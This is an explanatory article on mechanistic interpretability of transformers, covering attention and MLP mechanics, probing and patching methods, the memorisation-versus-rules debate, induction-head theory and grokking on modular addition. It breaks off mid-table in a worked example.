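# What mechanistic studies show about the internal algorithms of transformer language models

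## How a transformer computes, and what memorising and generalising mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability than before. Nearly all such models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its designers chose the layout and the training procedure, but nobody wrote the method a finished model uses to reach an answer. That method forms during training in the weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers.

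Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained model computes its answers. Researchers look for the components that compute a particular answer, then change them to see whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts. Much of the interest in the results comes from a dispute over whether a language model that answers correctly is retrieving something stored during training or applying a rule that would work equally well on inputs absent from the training data.

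### One prompt through the layers

A tokeniser cuts the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model), and also encodes the token's position. At this point the vector for "is" contains nothing about France, so a prediction made from it could only reflect how often each token follows "is".

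From here on each position has a running vector, its residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in blocks. In each block a set of attention heads moves information between positions, and then an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write block ℓ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it:

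$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each step only adds to the vector, so the vector after the last block is the starting vector plus the output of every attention and MLP layer. Researchers can therefore examine how much each term contributed. Most methods in the field depend on this.

The MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a larger set of values, called neurons; the function σ suppresses some of them (the original transformer set negative values to zero); and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example of how such a layer could store a fact. One neuron becomes active when the stream represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single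 large weight connects that neuron to an output that represents "in San Francisco". In real networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features, which are usually directions in the vector space that represent some property.

The intervention studies that Beckmann and Queloz review suggest that, for a prompt like the one about France, MLP layers typically add associated facts to the stream at "France", and a head in a later block then carries the needed information to "is", where the model makes its prediction. The head has to be in a later block because it can read earlier positions only as they stand when its own block runs. If the stream at "France" acquires the fact in block 20, a head in block 10 cannot use it.

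Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if "Paris" scores 3 above "Rome", it is about 20 times as probable ($e^3 \approx 20$). Researchers therefore often track the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. Since the final vector is a sum, they can apply the unembedding matrix to each term separately to find how much it contributes to that difference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method captures a component's direct effect on the output but misses any effect it has by changing the input of later components.

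### Where a head reads and what it copies

Each attention head has four weight matrices of its own. Write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_t$ for the current position, and a key $W_K x_s$ and a value $W_V x_s$ for every position $s$ up to and including the current one. A large dot product between query and key produces a large attention weight:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\!\big((W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp\!\big((W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_u)/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

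Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The output matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted values back into the residual stream.

Suppose the scores at "is" for the five tokens are 0, 2, 0, 4 and 0. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the total gives "France" a weight of 0.84, "capital" 0.11, and each of the others about 0.015. The head then adds a blend to the stream at "is", mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "France".

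The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the result only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect it only through $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes. Training can shape these two products quite differently. Two heads might both attend fully to "France" while one copies the capital and the other copies the language. A plot of attention weights shows where a head reads but not what it writes.

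Heads can also work in series. A later head's keys may depend on what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

These parts vary across current models. Llama 3 uses a modified form of attention and a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a mixture of experts. Researchers still state most of their results in terms of the classical layout above.

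### Two meanings of in-context learning

None of the above changes the weights, yet a model often does better late in a prompt than early in it. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, where the model answers from what it stored in its weights during training. The term "in-context learning" has two uses, which do not always refer to the same thing.

"In-context learning" has two meanings. The first is success on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives some worked examples, such as "Peru: Lima. Kenya: Nairobi. France:", and the model has to continue the pattern. The second is a fall in loss as the model gets further into a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and a common measure compares the average loss at the 500th token of a document with that at the 50th. A model that merely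 copies repeated names and phrases will do well on this measure, since long documents repeat themselves, but may still fail to infer an unfamiliar task from three examples. Few-shot success is also ambiguous, because the model may learn a new task from the examples or may only use them to identify which task already stored in its weights to perform.

### What a probe, an ablation and a patch can establish

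A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour. Each of the usual tests supports only part of the claim that one has found the circuit for capitals.

The weakest method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal vectors. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ and checks the sign. If a probe on the stream at "is" can distinguish European countries from African ones, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself from partial information in the vector. To guard against this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real labels.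 A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the model may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what the model can no longer do. If "Paris" is no longer the top prediction, the model needed that component under those conditions. If the answer does not change, the component may still have contributed, because another may carry the same information. Zeroing a component can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the test itself causes some of the damage.

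Activation patching uses a better-matched replacement, taken from a second run. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, one runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an internal value, and inserts it at the same place in the run on "the capital of France is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that value carries the information about which country is in question, and replacing it was enough to change the answer with the rest of the French run left in place. The size of the effect can be measured by the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". If the difference is +3 in the French run and −3 in the Italian one, and the patch brings the French run to −2, the patch has covered five sixths of the distance between the two runs.

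But patching can only identify components whose values differ between the two prompts. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the components that make the answer a city have much the same values in both runs, and swapping them has no visible effect. Finding those components would require a different contrasting prompt, such as one asking for the currency of France.

To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, researchers do the reverse. They keep the circuit intact, replace everything outside it with values from a reference run, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This is one way to measure faithfulness, the degree to which the proposed explanation matches the computation the model performs. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. The remainder may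 be noise, backup pathways, or a second method that takes over on awkward inputs. The last possibility matters most in a dispute about whether a model uses rules or lookup.

### Reproduction, method and reach

People who argue about whether language models "just memorise" are often arguing about different things.

One kind of memorisation is verbatim memorisation, in which a model given the beginning of a passage from its training data continues it word for word. Anyone with access to the training text can check for this. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes work showing that models also assemble memorised passages from partly overlapping versions scattered through the data, so counting exact duplicates understates how much they memorise.

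Memorising and generalising can also refer to the method a model uses. To add two numbers between 0 and 99, a model could store each of the 10,000 answers separately, which is lookup, or run one computation that works for every sum, which is a generalising algorithm. The two methods would score the same on sums that occurred in training, but their scores would differ on sums held back from training, because a pure lookup table has no entries for those. A model could also use something in between, such as a few dozen partial rules that each cover part of the table. Some tasks require lookup. No rule leads from a country's name to its capital's name, so a model that gets capitals right must have stored them.

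Finally, a model can generalise within its training distribution but not beyond it. For example, it may correctly add every pair of numbers below 100 held back from training but fail on three-digit numbers, because the computation it learned relies on numbers having two digits. Showing that a model uses a rule therefore does not settle how far the rule extends. Nor is the same model's ability to recite a licence agreement from memory evidence about how it adds.

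### The positions in the debate

The best-known sceptical phrase about language models, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021). They describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how the forms combine, without reference to meaning. Their claim is mostly about meaning, though readers often take it to be about copying. They argue that text alone doesn't give a system access to what speakers intend, and that readers supply the coherence they find in its output. Evidence that a model adds numbers by a general rule would count against "stitching" but do little to weaken the claim about meaning.

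Ted Chiang's essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) compares a language model to a lossily compressed image, which keeps an approximation of the original and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang notes that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He took the errors of GPT-3, a model from 2020, on longer numbers as a sign that it had not worked out those rules. Later models handle much longer sums, but higher accuracy alone does not show whether they have learned a general method for arithmetic.

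Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, calls what language models do approximate retrieval. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he reports that GPT-4 solved roughly a third of a set of block-stacking problems, and that its performance collapsed when the experimenters renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic. A planner that used the structure of the problem would have done equally well after the renaming. This is good evidence about GPT-4's method, even without examining its internals, but it doesn't hold for all later models. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati repeated the test later in 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, it solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the renamed ones. Retrieval based on familiar wording can't explain that many successes on the renamed problems,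 but the gap shows that the names still affected the model's performance.

Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, disputes an assumption that the sceptics and their opponents tend to share, namely that memorising is what a learner does when it fails to generalise. He counts a training example $i$ as memorised to the extent that its presence in the training set $S$ changes the outcome on that same example, for a training procedure $T$:

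$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[\text{correct on } i \mid T(S)\big] - \Pr\big[\text{correct on } i \mid T(S \setminus i)\big]$$

An example that is the only one of its kind among $n$ training examples may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may belong to a rare kind that makes up about $1/n$ of all cases. The learner cannot distinguish the two. When the data have a long tail, rare kinds together make up a sizeable share of future inputs, and a learner that does not store its single examples will get many of those inputs wrong. Feldman's theorems concern classification and do not transfer directly to text generation, but the reasoning seems hard to dispute for things like facts about obscure people and places. It also means that finding stored examples in a model is not evidence that the model lacks rules.

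Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model's internal mechanisms can justify saying that it understands. They start from the idea, common in epistemology, that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three grades of it. The lowest is a feature that unites many descriptions of one thing. The second is a set of stored or updated links between such features that amount to facts about the world. The third is a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts with the principle behind them. Researchers found an example of the lowest grade in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. One feature became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and when they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

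The two philosophers themselves raise the obvious objection that any good predictor will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world. We can find jet streams in a climate model without supposing that the model understands them. They reply that in the cases they rely on, the model uses the representation, since changing it changes the output to match. This seems to answer the charge of mere correlation. Whether causal use is enough for understanding depends on one's theory of understanding, which ablation experiments can't settle. The philosophers also concede more to sceptics than the summary of their view suggests, since they expect crude heuristics and general circuits to coexist in one model and want the question of understanding considered separately for each task.

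### What internal evidence adds to test scores

A test score can show how a model gets its answers only if the test items, and anything close to them, were absent from training. We seldom know this for models trained on much of the web. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score. Even when the test items are new, a model can get them right for a bad reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a method that works on ordinary photographs but fails when the fish is in the water.

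Internal evidence helps because researchers can use a mechanism to predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. If a circuit for addition uses only the last two digits, they can predict which sums it will get wrong and then try them. Behavioural tests are still needed to check such predictions, and they take less effort than internal analysis and cover far more of a model's behaviour.

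The choice of what to study also biases the evidence. Sharkey and colleagues define the field as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation, and they criticise "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers deliberately pick tasks that are simple to define and analyse. Such tasks are likely to be solvable by a compact rule. A long list of circuits is good evidence that transformers can learn rules, but much weaker evidence about how large a share of a model's ordinary answers those rules produce.

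## Mathematical analysis: the induction circuit and theories of how it forms

Language models are easiest to search for rules when they are small enough to write out as a single equation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They regard their other simplifications, such as ignoring normalisation, as superficial, but call their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness.

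Without MLP layers, the attention weights are the only non-linear part of the model. If they are held fixed, the rest is a chain of matrix multiplications. Elhage and colleagues multiply out this chain, a step they call path expansion, to get a sum in which each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the output logits.

### What each extra layer adds

A model with no layers turns the current token into a vector and the vector straight into logits. The logits are $W_U W_E\, e_t$, where $e_t$ represents the token at position $t$ (a vector with a single 1 in that token's place), $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so at best it can reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows the current one. For example, "Obama" gets a high score after "Barack", whatever the text is about. The same term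 appears in the expansion of every larger model, because the residual stream provides a direct path from embedding to unembedding.

One attention layer adds a term for each head $h$:

$$\mathrm{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, e_s$$

Each head now amounts to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score between the current token and any earlier token. The other gives how much attending to that earlier token changes each logit. Together they encode skip-trigrams, patterns in which a token somewhere earlier changes what the model predicts after the current one. In one of the trained models, for example, "Israel" earlier in the text makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset".

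With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so this is close to a compressed form of the lookup that sceptics describe. The compression causes characteristic errors. One table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the other links it to "mind" and "bay", but neither links all three words of a phrase. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the trained weights.

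By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in these one-layer models copy, meaning they raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. But they do this only when the copied token often follows the current one in text generally, so even copying depends on stored statistics about which tokens go together.

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values. If it enters the values, the pair behaves like one head that moves information in two hops. Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-hop terms from a trained two-layer model and found that its loss changed only slightly. The important connection in that model ran through the keys, from a single first-layer head to several second-layer heads, which were induction heads.

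### The circuit on "the cat sat the"

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position it attends mainly to the position just before and writes a transformed copy of that token into the stream, in effect a mark that means "preceded by such-and-such". The second-layer head builds its keys from these marks and its query from the current token. Suppose the model has read "the cat sat the" and must predict the next word:

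| Position | Token | Mark from the first-layer head | Score from the final "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | 0 |
| 2 | cat | preceded by "the" | 5 |
| 3 | sat | preceded by "cat" | 0 |
| 4 | the | preceded by "sat" | 0 |

The query from the final "the" matches the mark at position 2. Since $e^5 \approx 148$, softmax gives that position $148/(148+3) \approx 0.98$ of the attention. The head then copies the token at that position, "cat", which raises its logit.

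A score of 5 is enough here only because the text is short. If there were 1,000 positions and the other 999 still had scores of zero, a position with a score of 5 would get only 13 per cent of the attention. It would need a score of about 10.8 to get 98 per cent again. To keep the same share, the score has to rise with the logarithm of the text's length.

To see why this works on pairs that never occurred in training, consider what the weights have to store. The circuit depends on two products of matrices:

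$$M_{\text{match}} = W_E^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, (W_O W_V)_{\text{prev}}\, W_E, \qquad M_{\text{copy}} = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

The subscript "prev" marks the previous-token head, and the other attention matrices belong to the induction head. Both products need large values on the diagonal, so that each token matches the mark it leaves through the previous-token head and raises its own logit. Each diagonal has 50,000 entries, far fewer than the 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs of tokens, and no entry in either product represents "the" followed by "cat". The model must have learned to recognise and copy each of these two tokens, but they need not have appeared side by side in the training data.

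Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the two-layer model a string of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics about language would be useless. The induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current one on its previous appearance. The weights were also consistent with the account. Both products had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head, as expected of matrices that map tokens to themselves but not of random ones. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalue test is imperfect, because some matrices pass it while lowering certain tokens' own scores. Together, the two results are still strong evidence that this small model runs a general procedure, though a narrow one that will be wrong whenever the second "the" introduces something new.

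Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. If the residual stream contains position information, a head can find the earlier "the" and copy its position, and a later head can then attend to the position after it. We therefore can't tell which of these procedures a model uses just by seeing it continue a repeated sequence.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

In the worked example, the second head can find "cat" only because an earlier layer has marked it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer, which has no such marks to use, must be very large to solve the task on long texts. If the layer has $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, and it solves the task on all texts of length $n$, then $h \times m \times p$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

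The proof recasts the transformer's task as a game between two players. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a number $i$. Alice sends Bob one message, after which he must name her $i$-th bit. Since she doesn't know $i$, she has to send at least $k$ bits. The two players then build a text by alternating their tokens. Bob writes a question mark just before Alice's $i$-th bit and zeros in his other slots, and the text ends with another question mark. The correct next token is the one that followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob has to name.

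A one-layer transformer would let Alice send it in a short message. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the whole text, and the weights on Alice's tokens depend only on those tokens, their positions and the final question mark, all of which she knows. For each head, she can send the average over her own tokens and their total weight, and Bob can combine these with the same quantities for his tokens. The message takes about $h \times m \times p$ bits, so that product cannot be much smaller than $k$, which is about half of $n$. This method fails with two layers because the first layer may mix information from Bob's tokens into Alice's before the second layer reads them, so she can no longer compute her share alone.

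Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension, and a precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$. The gap between one and two layers is exponential, but it concerns how the required size grows with $n$. For a single layer with 12 heads, dimension 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 147,000, so the theorem does not exclude a one-layer solution for texts of a thousand tokens. Training may still fail to find such a solution. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) had difficulty training one-layer models on such a task, but succeeded with two layers.

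*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP are enough for the basic circuit. A harder version requires the last $k$ tokens to match instead of just one, and averages over the tokens that followed earlier matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each still suffice for any $k$, whereas the best earlier constructions needed a third layer or more heads. The MLP between the two attention layers does the extra computation.

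Take $k = 2$ and the text "the cat sat the cat". At each position, the first head blends the two preceding tokens, weighting the nearer and farther ones in the ratio 3 to 9 to record their order. At "sat" it produces 0.25 "cat" + 0.75 "the". At the final "cat", the latest two tokens must be represented by the same blend for the second head to find the match, but the first head produces 0.25 "the" + 0.75 "sat" there. The MLP removes "sat", the token with the largest weight, adds the current token, "cat", and rescales to get 0.25 "cat" + 0.75 "the". The second head then finds the match at "sat" and copies that token.

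When the researchers trained a two-layer model on sequences with $k = 3$, the first head's attention increased with distance over three tokens and then dropped to zero, as in the construction. But the construction uses vectors of dimension $6S + 3$ for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 would need 300,003 dimensions, while the largest models Elhage and colleagues mention have tens of thousands. The proof does not cover the interference caused by representing tokens in far fewer dimensions.

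### How gradient descent might build the circuit

Training will not necessarily find a circuit just because one exists. The induction circuit looks hard to learn because a previous-token head is of little use until a later head reads the information it writes, and the later head has nothing to match until that information is there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, nevertheless found that induction heads form in language models, often abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) links a sudden fall in the loss of small models to the formation of these heads.

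Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text in which some tokens follow fixed bigram statistics and others follow pairings that change from one sequence to the next. They simplified the model to keep the analysis manageable, freezing the token embeddings at random values and leaving the MLP out of the first layer. The model learned the fixed statistics quickly and the induction head more slowly.

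They describe the weight matrices as associative memories, sums of the form $W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top$. Multiplying $W$ by a stored input $u_j$ returns approximately the associated output $v_j$, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the other terms almost vanish. On this account, the induction circuit itself consists of stored associations, roughly one per token, between a token and its own mark, which complicates the contrast between rules and lookup. The circuit counts as a general rule because those associations work in any combination. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) adds to such a circuit a feed-forward store of pretrained knowledge, which in that construction can only lower the scores of unsuitable tokens, not raise the score of a particular one.

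Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, offer an explanation of how the first head begins to form. Their data are Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. They show that the first updates to the attention weights are largest between positions that carry the most information about each other. In a Markov chain, no earlier token is more informative about a given token than its immediate predecessor, so the first layer becomes a previous-token head. The proof concerns a "disentangled" transformer whose parts are trained in stages and which keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to a shared stream.

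*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a similar result for a model closer to the standard design, but only for $k = 1$. It trains only the first layer's positional scores and one scaling factor in the second layer, and assumes that everything else already has nearly ideal values. Neither proof explains how all the parts could form together.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, address the abruptness of the circuit's formation. They isolate the first layer's copying step in a one-layer model whose task is to output the previous token at every position. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior over the weights, rather than following the training process. Two numbers describe the pattern: a basic weight $u$ on every position, which measures how much the head spreads its attention evenly, and an extra weight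 $c$ on the previous token, which measures how much it copies. With softmax attention and few training examples, the most probable pattern is close to even. As the number of examples grows, a second candidate with strong copying appears and becomes steadily more probable. In the case they plot, it becomes more probable than the first at about 300 examples, so the most probable pattern changes abruptly. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, copying develops gradually. Sampling from the calculated distribution and ordinary training both confirmed the transition.

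This is good evidence that softmax can make the copying step appear suddenly. But the jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, not as a single run proceeds. The most probable solution for a given dataset may differ from the one an optimiser has reached after a given number of steps. The theory also leaves out the second layer and uses very wide models that receive the right answer at every position.

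In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) let all the components train at once. They consider a family of tasks, including associative recall and longer chains of lookups, that stay the same when the names of the tokens are swapped. They prove that if an attention-only transformer starts training in a certain small region of weight space, it never leaves that region. Within the region, a few coordinates describe the whole model, and each corresponds to an elementary action such as matching a token to itself or shifting attention back by one position.

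In this reduced description, the statistics of the data determine whether the model learns to use the prompt or to answer from its weights. Where several in-context circuits would solve the same task, the random starting values determine which one the model learns, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Two models with the same architecture, trained on the same data, could thus end up with different algorithms. Musat and colleagues prove that training stays in the region once it is there, but they show only by experiment that it gets there from an ordinary starting point. Natural language also lacks the symmetry they assume, since "the" and "Knesset" differ greatly in frequency and in what can follow them.

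### A model that learns a rule and its exceptions

In Bietti's data, each token is determined by either stored statistics or the prompt. Many real tasks mix a rule with exceptions that must be memorized. The English past tense, for example, has the regular "jumped" and the irregular "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study the simplest version of such a task that they can solve exactly.

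Each training input is a random vector $x$ with $d$ entries. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label follows the rule $y = \mathrm{sign}(w_\star \cdot x)$, where the hidden vector $w_\star$ is the same for every example. With probability $\varepsilon$, the example is a "fact", and its label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The training data does not mark which examples are facts. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the arbitrary labels of the facts it was trained on.

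A linear classifier cannot do both well. It has a single direction to adjust, and bending that direction towards the exceptions pulls it away from the rule. Farné and colleagues then analyse kernel methods, which predict the label of an input by comparing it with every training example. A function $K(\rho)$ gives the strength of each comparison, where $\rho$ is the similarity of the two inputs, and in their setting only two features of $K$ matter:

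$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

Two different random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $\rho$ is close to 0 for a new input and only the slope $\mu_1^2$, the part that learns the rule, has any influence. The quantity $\mu_\star^2$ adds an extra response when the input is the training example itself ($\rho = 1$). It works like a separate memory slot for each example, which can hold an exception without affecting predictions for other inputs.

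The main result concerns kernel regression with squared error. Such methods normally include a penalty $\lambda$ that discourages them from fitting the training labels too closely. As long as the memory component is not too large, the penalty that gives the best performance on the rule satisfies

$$\lambda_{\text{opt}} + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

The memory component can therefore replace the penalty. When $\mu_\star^2$ equals the right-hand side, the best penalty is zero, and the learner recalls every fact while making as few errors on new inputs as this method allows. With 10 per cent facts, the two sides are equal when $\mu_\star^2$ is about 0.94 times $\mu_1^2$. If the memory component is smaller, the learner can reach that minimum error only by forgetting some facts, while a larger one lets it recall every fact but causes more errors on new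 inputs.

In one case with 10 per cent facts and two rule examples per dimension, the lowest error on new inputs was 20.8 per cent, against 20.1 per cent for an ideal statistician who knew how the data arose. The gap matters more with plentiful data, when the kernel method needs four times as many examples to halve its error, compared with twice as many for the ideal statistician. The method learns just as slowly with any other penalty or kernel, so memorising is not the cause. It is an open question whether some network can learn the rule at the ideal rate and also keep the facts. With the hinge loss, another common loss function, the best settings for learning the rule and recalling the facts are close but not identical.

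Farné and colleagues also tried networks that learn their own features. They trained image classifiers on 6,144 pictures, of which 1,228 were cars with random labels and the rest were cats and dogs with correct ones. They then froze the learned features and refitted only the final layer under different penalties. The version of the four-layer network that classified new cats and dogs best also gave every car its assigned label. A two-layer network did better than random features on both the new animals and the cars, but the version that classified new animals best gave some cars a label other than the assigned one. They do not attribute the difference between the networks to depth alone.

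None of these learners is a transformer, but the solved model illustrates a consequence of Feldman's argument, that stored examples are no evidence against rules. The same weights would show pure recall if tested only on the facts and a rule if tested only on new inputs. The useful questions are how a network divides its capacity between recall and rules, and which of the two produces a given answer. The model is less informative about facts in language because its recall is tested only on the exact training inputs, whereas a language model has to name the capital of France however the user phrases the question.

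### From proofs to trained language models

The theorems differ in how broadly they apply to trained models. Sanford's lower bound holds for any one-layer transformer that solves the task, however it was trained, even if it performs arbitrary computation at each position after the attention step. Constructions such as the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can* show only that suitable weights exist, and a trained model may use different ones. The theories of how the circuit forms depend on the most assumptions, because they simplify both the data and the network.

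Elhage and colleagues report that large models contain many induction heads, and that these too rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The basic circuit is therefore not an artefact of small models. It is less clear how much of a large model's behaviour the circuit explains. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so an attention-only analysis can cover less than a third of the weights. Induction heads in trained models can also continue sequences that repeat only approximately, but the constructions above require identical tokens and do not explain which tokens a trained head will treat as similar enough.

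## Controlled experiments: small transformers that learn modular addition

Researchers can train a small transformer on a task with a known rule, then examine its weights to see which algorithm it learned. The task they have studied most closely is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

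With a modulus of $p$ there are only $p^2$ possible pairs of inputs, so an experimenter can train the network on some of them and test it on all the rest. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

### Generalisation long after the training examples are fitted

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind, including addition, division and the composition of permutations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Accuracy on the training examples was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out examples barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

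The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing one more percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 per cent down to 25 multiplies the time by between five and eight. With larger training sets, the two accuracies rose more or less together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes tested. On some operations, the network never generalised. With $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorised, even when 95 per cent of the table was in the training set.

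### Addition as rotation

High accuracy on held-out sums shows that a network has learned a method that generalises, but doesn't identify the method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method used by a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and began to answer nearly all the others correctly after about 10,000 passes over the training data.

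The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and its embedding matrix stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for the two inputs. With $A$ short for the angle $w_k a$ and $B$ for $w_k b$, they use the standard identities:

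$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\,\cos B + \cos A\,\sin B$$

The output matrices turn these into a logit for each candidate answer $c$, adding up several frequencies with weights $\alpha_k$:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is at its maximum of 1. Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment, because adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine.

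Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the position of 1. With all the $\alpha_k$ equal to 1, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
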